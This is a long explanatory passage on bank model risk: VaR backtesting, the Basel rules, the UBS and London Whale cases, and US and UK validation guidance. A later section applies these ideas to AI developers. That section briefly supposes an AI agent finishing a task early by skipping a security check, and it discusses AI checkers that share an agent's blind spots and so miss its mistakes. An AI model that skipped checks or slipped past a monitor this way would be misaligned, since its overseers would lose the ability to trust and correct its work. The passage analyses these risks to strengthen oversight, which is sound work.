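In the red zone, the multiplier should rise to four automatically, and the bank must start improving its model at once. The Committee allowed one exemption, to be used only under "the most extraordinary circumstances". After a sudden change in how markets behave, which it called a regime shift, a sound model can have many exceptions for a single reason, and the supervisor may require the bank to update the model quickly instead of raising the multiplier.

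### Testing for frequency and clustering

Researchers mostly use two other tests. The first, from the economist Paul Kupiec, checks whether exceptions occur at the right rate. It compares the likelihood of the record if the true rate is 1% with the likelihood if the true rate is whatever the bank experienced. For x exceptions in T days, the likelihood at rate p is

L(p) = p^x × (1 − p)^(T − x),

and the test statistic is 2 × [ln L(x/T) − ln L(0.01)]. With a correct model and plenty of data, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

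Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. Then ln L(0.02) is −24.51 and ln L(0.01) is −25.49, so the statistic is 2 × 0.98 = 1.96. The test doesn't reject the model, although the bank is already in the yellow zone. It first rejects at seven exceptions, where the statistic is 5.5. It also rejects a model with no exceptions in 250 days, where the statistic is 5.0, because the VaR seems too high. This is weak evidence against the model, since a correct model has an 8% chance of a year without exceptions. The zones can't produce this rejection because they check only for too many exceptions.

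Peter Christoffersen's test adds a check on timing. If a model adjusts correctly to changing markets, an exception today should not make one tomorrow any more likely. The test compares the rate of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the rate on all other days. Suppose two banks each have five exceptions in 250 days. At the first bank they are months apart, and the clustering statistic is about 0.2. At the second they fall on five days in a row, and the statistic is about 31, well above the same cutoff of 3.84. The Basel rules give both banks a multiplier of 3.40, even though the second had no time to rebuild its capital between large losses.

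The usual version of Christoffersen's test checks only whether an exception on one day is related to an exception the day before. It can therefore miss exceptions that come every third day, a pattern that is hardly better for a bank than exceptions on consecutive days.

### What a clean record can hide

The Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far beyond the VaR than about those just over it. The count doesn't measure how large each loss is, so a bank can take large risks without leaving the green zone. Suppose a bank earns a steady premium by selling insurance against an event that has a one in 250 chance of happening each day. Because the event is rarer than one day in a hundred, a 99% VaR leaves it out. The bank would expect one exception a year whether the payout was $5 million or $5 billion.

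A count also reflects the portfolios the bank held over the past year, which may differ from the one it holds now. If a bank trades government bonds until the autumn and then switches to mortgage securities, most of its record comes from the bonds. The model may estimate the risk of government bonds well but that of mortgage securities badly, and the count can't show this until the new positions have had time to lose money.

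### What the first studies found

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) provided the first direct evidence on models in use. Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained the daily VaR and trading results of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000, and divided each bank's figures by its own standard deviation to conceal its identity. Together, the banks had 16 exceptions in 3,640 trading days, while correct models would have produced about 36.

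Fourteen of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. In those three months the banks had exceptions on 3.6% of their trading days. In all the other months combined they had two, when correct models would have had about 33. The VaR figures were too high in ordinary times and too low in the crisis, so the total count made the models look merely cautious. At one bank, the losses exceeded the VaR by almost six standard deviations on average. If daily results followed a bell curve, a loss one standard deviation beyond the 99% VaR should occur on only 0.04% of days.

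On these figures, only one of the six banks would have left the green zone. It had five exceptions in the three months, and none of the others had more than three in the whole period. The clustering test did little better, rejecting two banks.

Berkowitz and O'Brien also compared the banks' models with a much simpler GARCH model, which forecasts volatility from the bank's own recent profits and losses and ignores its current positions. From the three months before August 1998 to the three months of the crisis, the simple model's VaR rose by 80% to 250% for four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaR figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The simple model's exceptions still clustered somewhat, but it required less capital on average, and losses beyond its VaR were no larger. The banks' models adjusted slowly partly because they had to use at least a year of price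 history, which kept banks from relying on only a few months of data, whether turbulent or quiet.

Canadian banks were even more cautious. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) extracted daily VaR figures and trading results from the annual reports of the six largest banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days between 1999 and 2005, when about 74 would be expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%.

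This is surprising, because a higher VaR means a higher capital requirement, and regulators had worried about banks understating their risk. Pérignon and colleagues attribute the inflated figures to extreme caution and to banks making too little allowance for diversification when adding up the VaR of different businesses. Berkowitz and O'Brien had found the same practice at several US banks, which simply summed the figures. They also noted that the fees in reported profits reduce the number of exceptions, and that a one-sided test gives banks a reason to be cautious. Banks with less modelling experience had the most inflated figures, perhaps because their managers trusted the models less.

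An inflated VaR makes backtesting less sensitive. If a bank's VaR is 50% too high, its portfolio's volatility can rise by half before exceptions reach the normal rate of 1%. The inflated VaR is also less useful for managing risk, because it is far from the losses the bank actually expects.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern on a larger scale in the financial crisis. They studied five large US banks from the early 2000s through the crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates not significantly different from 1%. But almost all the exceptions came after June 2007. From then on, three banks had rates of 2.7% to 4%, and the other two had rates of 5% and 10%. A rate of 10% means about 25 exceptions a year. The banks' VaR figures took months to reflect the change in markets, partly because they were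 calculated from price histories that covered three years on average.

A total can hide differences between banks as well as between years. Chen and Zheng's *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks* reports 47 exceptions in 4,340 trading days at five Canadian banks during the crisis, close to the 43 expected, but the results differed from bank to bank.

### UBS in 2007

The Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions from 1999 until July 2007. It then had 29 by the end of the year, according to its *Annual Report* for 2007. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), an article in the trade publication Risk, lists 16 for the third quarter, the most of any bank it covers, so the other 13 came in the fourth. UBS had enough exceptions for the red zone within about two months of the first one.

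Other banks also had more exceptions that quarter, though the figures are hard to compare because the banks used different confidence levels. Credit Suisse had seven at the 99% level. At the 95% level, where about three exceptions a quarter are normal, Bear Stearns had ten, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three. Lehman's count was therefore normal, though the bank failed a year later.

In hindsight, UBS's years without an exception were also a warning. A correct 99% model would have had about 21 exceptions over that time, and the chance of it having none is less than one in a billion. But anyone who tested for too few exceptions would have concluded that UBS's VaR was too high, and might have suggested that the bank could hold less capital.

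The exceptions came too late to warn UBS about its US mortgage securities, which caused most of its losses. UBS's supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, later investigated whether and why the bank had recognised the extent of its exposure only in August 2007, according to the commission's *UBS Subprime Report* (2008). The exceptions had only just begun by then. An earlier warning might have let UBS sell, but buyers had largely disappeared by the time the exceptions appeared. UBS wrote that this illiquidity prevented it from reducing its positions significantly.

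The extra capital was also small compared with the losses. UBS's risk-weighted assets for market risk rose from 19.9 billion to 42.1 billion Swiss francs during 2007. At the 8% minimum, that raised the capital requirement from about 1.6 billion to 3.4 billion francs. The higher multiplier can account for only part of the increase, since raising it from three to four adds one third. Swissinfo's *UBS revival hinges on market upturn* (2008) reports a loss of 12.5 billion francs for the fourth quarter alone.

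The cap on the multiplier helped UBS. Its 29 exceptions in a year imply that its model covered about 88% of days. By the Committee's own reasoning, which assumes a normal distribution, that coverage would have required a multiplier of about 5.8.

The count did give supervisors firm grounds to demand a better model and more capital for the following year. UBS began to represent its mortgage positions in more detail, but markets got worse in the meantime. Campbell surveyed large banks in *The risk of value-at-risk* and found that exceptions rose sharply in 2008.

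### The exceptions of March 2020

The next big test of the international backtesting rules came when markets fell at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rules had barely changed, and the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* of December 2019 repeats much of the 1996 text word for word. Many banks had several exceptions within weeks, and the rules would have raised their multipliers during the crisis.

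Supervisors in Europe softened the effect. In April 2020 the ECB temporarily reduced the part of the multiplier that it sets for qualitative weaknesses, which offset the increase from new exceptions. In June the EU changed its law to let supervisors ignore, case by case, exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from defects in the model. The Basel Committee also gave banks more time to prepare for its new market-risk rules. On 27 March 2020 it moved the start date of the new tests in its *Internal models approach* to January 2023.

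The case for relief is that no model based on past prices could have predicted a pandemic. Since the exceptions all had one cause, they were weaker evidence about a model's quality than the same number of separate failures would have been. Higher capital requirements might also have pushed banks to sell assets or stop trading with customers when buyers were scarce.

Exceptions nearly always come in crises. If supervisors had excused those from August to October 1998, the six banks Berkowitz and O'Brien studied would have had two exceptions left in total. A supervisor who regularly excuses market shocks will have little left to count, and banks that expect to be excused will have less reason to build models that adjust quickly. Excusing exceptions is easier to defend if the bank must still fix its model, as the 1996 rules envisaged for regime shifts.

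### The current tests

The Basel Committee's new rules base capital on expected shortfall instead of VaR. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond a chosen percentile. In the invented portfolio, the five losses beyond the VaR of $2.3 million average $3.4 million, which is the expected shortfall at 99%. If the worst of them had been $48 million instead of $4.8 million, expected shortfall would have risen to $12.1 million, but VaR would not have changed. The rules use the 97.5% point, which includes more days than the 99% point.

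Expected shortfall is harder to backtest than VaR because it is an average, which can't be checked against a single day's result. It also requires more data for the same accuracy. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates of it from banks' own results understated the average loss beyond VaR during the crisis. Supervisors therefore still count exceptions to a one-day 99% VaR, even though that figure no longer directly determines the capital requirement.

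For the whole bank, the zones are the same as in 1996, though the middle one is now amber. The Basel Committee halved the basic multiplier to 1.5, and it rises to 1.70 at five exceptions and 2.00 at ten. In proportion these are the old penalties, so a bank in the red zone still needs a third more capital. Other parts of the test are stricter:

- Banks must backtest against both actual and hypothetical results, and the higher count applies.
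- They must leave fees and commissions out of both.
- A day with a missing forecast or result counts as an exception.
- A bank can exclude an exception that came from an input it isn't allowed to model, but only if its separate capital for that input exceeds the entire loss. If it lost €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million, €800,000 of separate capital isn't enough, even though the loss exceeded the VaR by only €500,000.

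Each trading desk also has its own backtest, because gains on one desk can hide losses on another. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99%, or more than 30 at 97.5%, in twelve months. A correct model would average 2.5 exceptions at 99% and about six at 97.5%. The limits are lenient enough that a desk whose 99% VaR actually covers only 95% of days stays within the 12-exception limit in 52% of years, according to the Committee's error rates.

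The other desk test, profit-and-loss attribution, checks whether the risk model describes the desk's positions properly. Every day the bank calculates the desk's hypothetical profit or loss with the pricing models it uses for its reported profits, then calculates the profit or loss for the same positions with the risk model. It compares the two series over 250 days in two ways.

The first is the Spearman correlation. The bank ranks the days in each series from worst to best and measures how closely the two rankings agree. The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For each amount, such as a loss of $1 million, the bank finds the share of days in each series with a result at or below it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares across all amounts. A desk is green if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is red if the correlation is below 0.70 or the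 gap is above 0.12, and amber otherwise.

The correlation and the gap detect different faults. If the risk model always showed exactly half of the real gain or loss, the rankings would agree perfectly, but the gap would show that the model's results were too small. If the model produced the right results on the wrong days, there would be no gap, but the correlation would be poor. A red desk has to use the standardised approach until it is green again and has met the exception limits for the past twelve months.

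The attribution test gets more evidence from a year than counting exceptions does, because all 250 days contribute, including the quiet ones. A supervisor can learn that a model leaves out an important risk before that risk causes a large loss. But the test compares one of the bank's models with another. If the traders' pricing models and the risk model both leave out house prices, their results will agree and the desk will pass.

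## Keeping model builders, users and validators apart

Someone has to ask what risks all of a bank's models leave out, and have enough authority to be heard. The people who built a model have already decided it is good enough, and the people who use it may benefit from its mistakes. Banks therefore give the job to a separate group, the validators.

For fifteen years the standard American account of how to do this was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It addressed model risk, the chance of harm from a model that is wrong or used for a purpose it doesn't fit. It applied to capital models and to any other quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score or the price of a derivative.

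### Who does what inside a bank

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which small businesses will default on their loans within a year. Four groups share the work:

- Developers choose the data and the method, build the model, test it and document how it works.
- The lending business owns the model. It uses the estimates to approve and price loans, and it answers for the results.
- Validators check the model before the bank starts using it and at intervals afterwards, and the bank's risk-control staff can restrict its use.
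- Internal auditors, who report to the board, check that everyone else has followed the process.

The auditors check whether the validation took place on schedule, whether the validators had the skill and the incentive to find faults, and whether the bank's list of models is complete. They don't repeat the validation itself. An auditor who helps validate models should not then assess the whole process.

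The separation between developers and validators is only partial. Developers know the model best, so the Federal Reserve and OCC let them do some of the validation work, as long as someone independent reviews that work critically and adds further tests.

### A validation, step by step

The validators first check conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design makes sense. They read the developers' documentation, compare the method with alternatives and ask whether the data resemble the loans the bank will make. A model built on loans to restaurants and shops may not work for farms. They also change the inputs to see how the output responds. If a one-point rise in interest rates moves the predicted default rate from 2% to 2.3%, the result is plausible, but a jump to 9% would mean the model is probably unstable.

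Validators next carry out outcomes analysis, comparing the model's predictions with what happened, using data the developers did not use to build it. Backtesting is one form of this analysis. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 loans a 2% chance of default, so the bank expected 200 defaults, but 260 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about 14, and 60 extra defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But businesses tend to default together in a recession, so the validators have to judge how much of the gap a bad year explains. They also check whether the loans the model rated riskiest defaulted most often. If so, the bank may only need to raise all the estimates.

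For forecasts that take years to test, the guidance recommends early-warning measures. In this example, such a measure could be the share of borrowers who miss a payment in the first few months.

The third element, ongoing monitoring, starts when the bank begins using the model. Staff check that the data feeds still work and that nobody has changed the code without permission, and they compare its estimates with those of other models. They also count overrides, the cases where loan officers overrule the model. If officers do this often and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs rebuilding.

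If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until the developers fix it, or should use it only under tight limits until then. If the model cannot be fixed, the bank should reject it. Under the 2011 guidance, banks had to review every model at least once a year.

### Effective challenge, inventories and bought-in models

Separating these roles can become a formality, so the Federal Reserve and OCC made "effective challenge" the guiding principle. They defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need an incentive to criticize the model, which depends on their separation from the developers and on how the bank pays them. They also need enough technical skill to argue with the developers and enough influence that the developers can't ignore them.

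Influence is the hardest of these to see from outside, but the guidance suggests that a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation can serve as evidence. If a validation team has reviewed a hundred models and the bank has changed none, either the models were unusually good or the bank ignored the team's findings.

Validators can only challenge models they know about. Banks therefore keep a model inventory, a list of every model in use, under development or recently retired. The inventory records each model's purpose, inputs, any restrictions on use, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. It also helps the bank find weaknesses that several models share. If twelve models rely on the same model's house-price forecast, an error in that forecast affects all of them.

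Banks buy many of their models from outside companies, which often keep the code secret. The bank still has to validate its own use of the model. It should ask the vendor how it built and tested the product, try different inputs, compare the results with other models and track performance on its own customers. It also needs a plan in case the vendor goes out of business. The OCC's *Risk Modeling* (2000) reported that banks with good validation procedures often found material errors in vendors' models. It called it a misconception that a widely sold model needed no checking because it had passed the test of the market, as some bankers had assumed.

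That bulletin, the predecessor of the 2011 guidance, already called for validators to be "as independent as possible" from the builders, and for internal audit to verify that no model entered use without the validators' formal approval. It also warned that people can change a model to evade risk limits or disguise losses. A small change in an assumption about future volatility can make a bank's exposure look much smaller, and senior managers will rarely notice.

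### The London Whale

In 2012, nine months after the Federal Reserve and the OCC published the new guidance, a very similar case began at JPMorgan Chase. London traders in its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives. These are contracts whose value depends on the chance that companies default. The trades lost at least $6.2 billion, and one of the traders became known in the market as the London Whale. JPMorgan's task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its report in March.

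In January 2012 the CIO's VaR exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. The CIO was preparing a new VaR model because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk, and senior managers learned by email that the new model was expected to cut the figure by 44%. The bank's Model Review Group approved the model at the end of the month. The CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, and the breach ended although the traders had not reduced their risk.

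An analyst inside the CIO built the model. According to the task force, he had never built a VaR model before and didn't get the help he asked for. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility.

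The reviewers had noticed the spreadsheets and described the process as prone to error, but they approved the model with a plan for the CIO to automate it later and required only limited backtesting. Twelve years earlier, the OCC had described an easy check for spreadsheet models, in which someone else builds the same model separately and compares the results. A second analyst working from the written method would have had a good chance of finding the wrong formula.

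The Model Review Group was formally independent because it was not part of the CIO. But it was short of time, since the CIO wanted its approval while the bank was over its limits. The task force found some evidence that this pressure had rushed the review and made the reviewers more willing to overlook the flaws. The group also lacked the standing, or the will, to make the CIO fix the spreadsheets first. The shortage of skilled staff was on the builder's side, which left the reviewers with more errors to catch.

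But better validation might not have prevented the loss, because the CIO ignored other warnings too. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April 2012. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report, lists one limit that the CIO exceeded by 1,074% and for 71 days. In February, another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. Managers who ignored these warnings might well have ignored a VaR breach, but the new model did remove one of the few warnings that covered the whole bank and reached its most senior managers.

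JPMorgan withdrew the model in May 2012. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades (Los Angeles Times, 2013). The OCC had published the right warning in 2000 and good guidance in 2011, but neither helped much without an examiner asking why the CIO's risk had halved in a day.

### What changed in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge and the same elements of validation, but it is shorter and less demanding of banks.

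| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither built nor use the model and have no stake in the result | Experts with enough independence to stay objective |
| Use before validation | When validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, and with other controls | Also for an urgent business need, with suitable controls |
| Regular review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
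| Model inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Common industry practice |
| Simple spreadsheets and fixed rules | Warning that spreadsheets are especially prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic and deterministic rules are outside the scope |
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Banks should make their policies consistent with it | No supervisory criticism |
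| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The most quoted change concerns independence. Under the new text, the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2011 guidance had already described independence as a means to an end, which supervisors should judge "by actions and outcomes". The London Whale case suggests that structure alone is not enough, since JPMorgan had a separate review group and still got a poor review.

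But an examiner can check structure before anything goes wrong, while a lack of rigour often becomes visible only after a loss. An examiner could formerly object simply because a bank's validators reported to the head of trading. Now the bank can reply that the validators' work is rigorous, and the examiner may have to redo much of it to disagree. The allowance for an urgent business need carries a similar danger, because a bank can claim to have one, as the CIO would have done in January 2012.

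The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they kept their power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds a weak validation therefore has to show that it makes the bank unsafe, which is hard while the model seems to work. The disclaimer does not affect the legal conditions for using a model to calculate capital.

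The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that the old guidance, SR 11-7, was legally a rule. Banks could reasonably complain that regulators had imposed it without the usual procedure for rules.

There is also a substantive case for the change. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes a shift from fighting the risk of bad models to recognising the risk of not using models. If a bank waits a year to validate a better fraud detector, criminals have another year to exploit the old one. On the other side, Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October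 to scrap recent policies that make it harder for them to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks.

Britain has kept more of the older approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in May 2023, and it took effect a year later for banks with approved internal models. Independent validation is one of its five principles. Banks must also name a senior manager responsible for managing model risk, which neither American text requires. The statement does not exclude AI, and it encourages banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that fall outside its definition of a model. The British approach makes it easier to identify who is responsible when a validation fails, though it doesn't guarantee that validators have enough time.

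### Generative and agentic AI

The American agencies excluded generative and agentic AI models from their guidance because they considered them "novel and rapidly evolving", and left each bank to decide on suitable controls. The guidance still covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that scores payments for fraud, but not to an AI agent that reads the score and blocks a customer's account.

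Some banks had already been adapting the old guidance. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets out how validators could adapt it to generative AI. The researchers work at Wells Fargo but write for themselves. They kept the 2011 elements of validation and added tests for invented facts, offensive language and prompts that get round a model's safety restrictions. They also described problems that ordinary models seldom have. A bank can't check the enormous dataset behind a vendor's model, the same question may produce different answers, and staff can easily use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody approved.

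Their examples are mostly summaries, research tools and first drafts, which a person can read before anyone acts on them. An agent that acts by itself is harder to validate. The opinion article on the new guidance adds that agents often work in networks, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. The old rules gave each model an owner and a validator, but when an error passes through five agents, none of their owners may be responsible for it. The article concludes that regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but took a risk by not replacing it.

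Since then, regulators have mostly gathered information about banks' use of AI. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon issue a request for information on the subject, including the use of agents. By June, supervisors were raising it in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* describes them as trying to understand how banks use the technology and not yet telling banks what to do. In a report quoted in Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC expected banks to consider generative and agentic AI for "material financial decisions" and listed validation among the unsolved difficulties.

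State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, moved a little faster. In September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners the most detailed federal framework for what it calls "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that here covers AI in general. Examiners may grade a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much power to act the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Uses with more serious consequences may need tighter limits on autonomy and more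 independent validation.

This fits AI agents better than the 2026 guidance does, because the guidance leaves out deterministic rules even when they move money. But the framework doesn't bind banks or set supervisory expectations for them, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An examiner can now ask who validated an agent, but the bank has no specific standard to meet.

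### When the developer is the heaviest user

AI developers have a harder time keeping these roles apart. Their engineers use the company's own models to write code and run experiments, some of which help build the next model. So the builders and the users are often the same people, and a safety team in the same company does much of the checking.

Expert users notice faults quickly and know whom to tell. But engineers, like traders, have little reason to question a result that suits them, such as a task that an agent finished early because it skipped a security check.

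Timing is another difficulty. A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but an AI developer often starts using a model internally before running the tests that precede a public release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, conclude that current external checks largely do not cover the risks of this internal use. A developer that followed the banking practice would need an approval step before its own staff could give a new model access to their code and computers.

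Developers can also use AI systems to test other AI systems, partly because people can't read everything that agents produce. This counts as independent checking only if the two systems make different mistakes. The OCC recommended building a second copy of a model because two separately built copies would rarely contain the same errors. Two AI models from one company may share training data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

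An AI checker that shares an agent's blind spot can miss far more mistakes than its test results suggest. Suppose an agent makes 50 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and the checker misses one mistake in ten. If it misses them at random, five get through. Now suppose the checker shares the agent's blind spot and can't recognise 30 of the 50. It misses those 30 plus two of the other 20, so 32 get through. A developer that had tested the checker only on mistakes planted by its own staff, all outside the blind spot, would still believe that the checker misses one in ten.

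A developer can reduce this problem by using a checker from another company and by having people review a random sample of the work, including work the checker passed. The sample has to be large enough to contain some of the missed mistakes. In the example, the checker missed 32 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, so a reviewer who reads 20 tasks at random has about an even chance of seeing none of them.

### Internal audit at AI developers

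Banks add internal auditors because validators can come under pressure too. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) bases its case on the "three lines" model that many financial firms use. The first line runs the business and is responsible for its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third is internal audit, which reports to the board instead of to senior management. Schuett argues that auditors could find safety practices that don't work, inform the board more accurately and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He concedes that audits slow a company down and that senior management can capture the auditors.

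Gomez and colleagues turn this into a set of design choices. The developer has to decide what the auditors examine, and the paper separates three levels:

- Model-level audits check what the AI model can do and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence, but they need scarce experts, can delay releases and go out of date fastest.
- System-level audits cover the surroundings, such as access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. They stay valid for longer, but they can't show how dangerous the model is.
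- Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and with what information. They are the cheapest, but they can miss technical failures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented its risks and procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it had not repaired a known weakness.

The second choice is who does the audits. Employees know the developer and can see secret material safely, but outsiders may not trust them. An outside firm looks more independent, but the developer has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The arrangement can also change over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its audits in 2018 and had moved most of them in-house by 2024.

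How often to audit is harder to settle. Annual audits are normal in most industries, but the paper puts major AI releases about 110 days apart, so three could come out between audits. Full audits every quarter would take up much of the safety staff's time. The paper suggests annual audits for slow-changing matters such as governance, more frequent ones where risks are highest, and rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after an incident. Even a rapid review would take about half the time between two releases.

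The last choice is how much information auditors can access. Auditors who see technical records can test the company's statements, but every extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. The options include giving senior auditors more access than others, letting people read material only in a secure room, and setting time limits.

As an example of limited access, the paper describes an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its own AI models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and saw little of the sensitive evidence behind them. That protects secrets, but it leaves the reviewer in a similar position to the SEC staff who accepted Bear Stearns' oral assurances. An internal head of audit could check the answers against the evidence, which is probably the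 strongest practical argument for having one.

Such an auditor still needs standards to audit against. If a developer has no written rule about who must approve a model before its engineers use it, the auditor can report that the rule is missing, but can't find that anyone broke it. The auditor also needs a board that will act on a bad report. Gomez and colleagues, following Schuett, note that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies led by their founders, where the founder whose decisions the auditor questions may have chosen much of the board.

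## How approved models understated risk before 2008

By 2007 the largest banks had approved trading models, independent risk control units and internal auditors, yet many of them badly underestimated how much they could lose on American mortgages. UBS is among the best-documented cases. It wrote down about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, far more than most of its competitors. In April 2008 it published an account of what had gone wrong. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's own lawyers and internal auditors prepared the investigation behind it, with help from outside law firms and accountants. A bank's explanation of its own losses deserves some suspicion, but the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, also made inquiries, and its *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirms the bank's conclusions in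 all relevant aspects.

An approved model can understate risk because its data include no bad years, it leaves out a source of risk, many banks react to similar models at once, or the bank prefers a low estimate. Missing data and omitted risks explain most of what went wrong with UBS's models. The evidence of deliberate under-reporting comes from other banks, and much of it is from later years.

### Data without a bad year

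UBS's largest loss, about $21.7 billion, came from a type of security with the highest credit rating, AAA. To create these securities, banks pooled thousands of mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to people with weak credit records), and sold claims on each pool in ranked slices, with the lowest slice taking the first losses. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) then bought low-ranked slices from many pools and divided the combined pool into ranked slices again. UBS kept the top slices, called super senior, and held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis.

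An invented example shows how a small rise in mortgage losses could destroy much of such a security's value. Suppose a CDO buys one slice from each of a hundred mortgage pools, and each slice absorbs losses between 5% and 8% of its pool. The CDO's own junior investors absorb losses up to 40% of the CDO's value, and the super senior investors, whose securities are rated AAA, absorb the rest. If every pool loses 5%, the CDO loses nothing. But if every pool loses 7%, each slice loses two-thirds of its value, and so does the CDO. The super senior investors then lose about 44% of their money.

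If only a few pools had failed, the junior investors would have absorbed the losses. The security's safety therefore depended on whether mortgages across the United States would default at the same time, and UBS's data covered no period in which they had. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk, reports that the bank's VaR and stress tests relied on five years of data from a period of growth. Tests based on those years would make the security look safe.

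UBS also relied too heavily on the rating. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission points out that a AAA rating on a super senior CDO did not mean the same as one on a government or company bond, because the slices beneath the CDO could disappear suddenly. The rating agencies, which the issuers paid, had not allowed for this either.

Stress tests should have caught the risks that the model missed, and UBS's top executives relied on them more than on any other risk measure. But the bank also built its stress scenarios from historical statistics and had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, so the tests missed the same risks as the model.

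Some people inside UBS saw part of the risk. Its research analysts published pessimistic material on subprime mortgages in 2007, including a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal audit mentioned in a risk committee meeting that these securities could erode quickly, but the commission found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee ordered a closer review of the investment bank's trading positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

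UBS came to make the same assumption about its emergency reserve. According to the bank's report, quoted in the blog post *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, this began when UBS's credit staff downgraded Japan in late 2002 or early 2003. The downgrade forced the unit that managed the reserve to cut its Japanese holdings, and it began buying American asset-backed securities. By June 2007 it held $30 billion of them, assuming it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't, and UBS wrote down almost $2 billion on the reserve.

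### Risks the model left out

UBS had bought protection against losses on many of its super senior securities, but some contracts covered losses only up to 2% to 4% of a position's value. The bank still counted the positions as hedged. If a $100 million holding fell by 44%, 4% protection would pay $4 million and leave a loss of $40 million.

Because UBS considered these positions "VaR neutral", they did not appear in its main risk reports. Senior managers saw only net figures, and a holding the bank regarded as fully hedged added nothing to those figures. Before the crisis, they had no concise overview of the bank's total exposure to the American mortgage market. In August 2007 that exposure was 173.8 billion Swiss francs, and UBS also had 66.1 billion francs of positions that would gain if that market fell.

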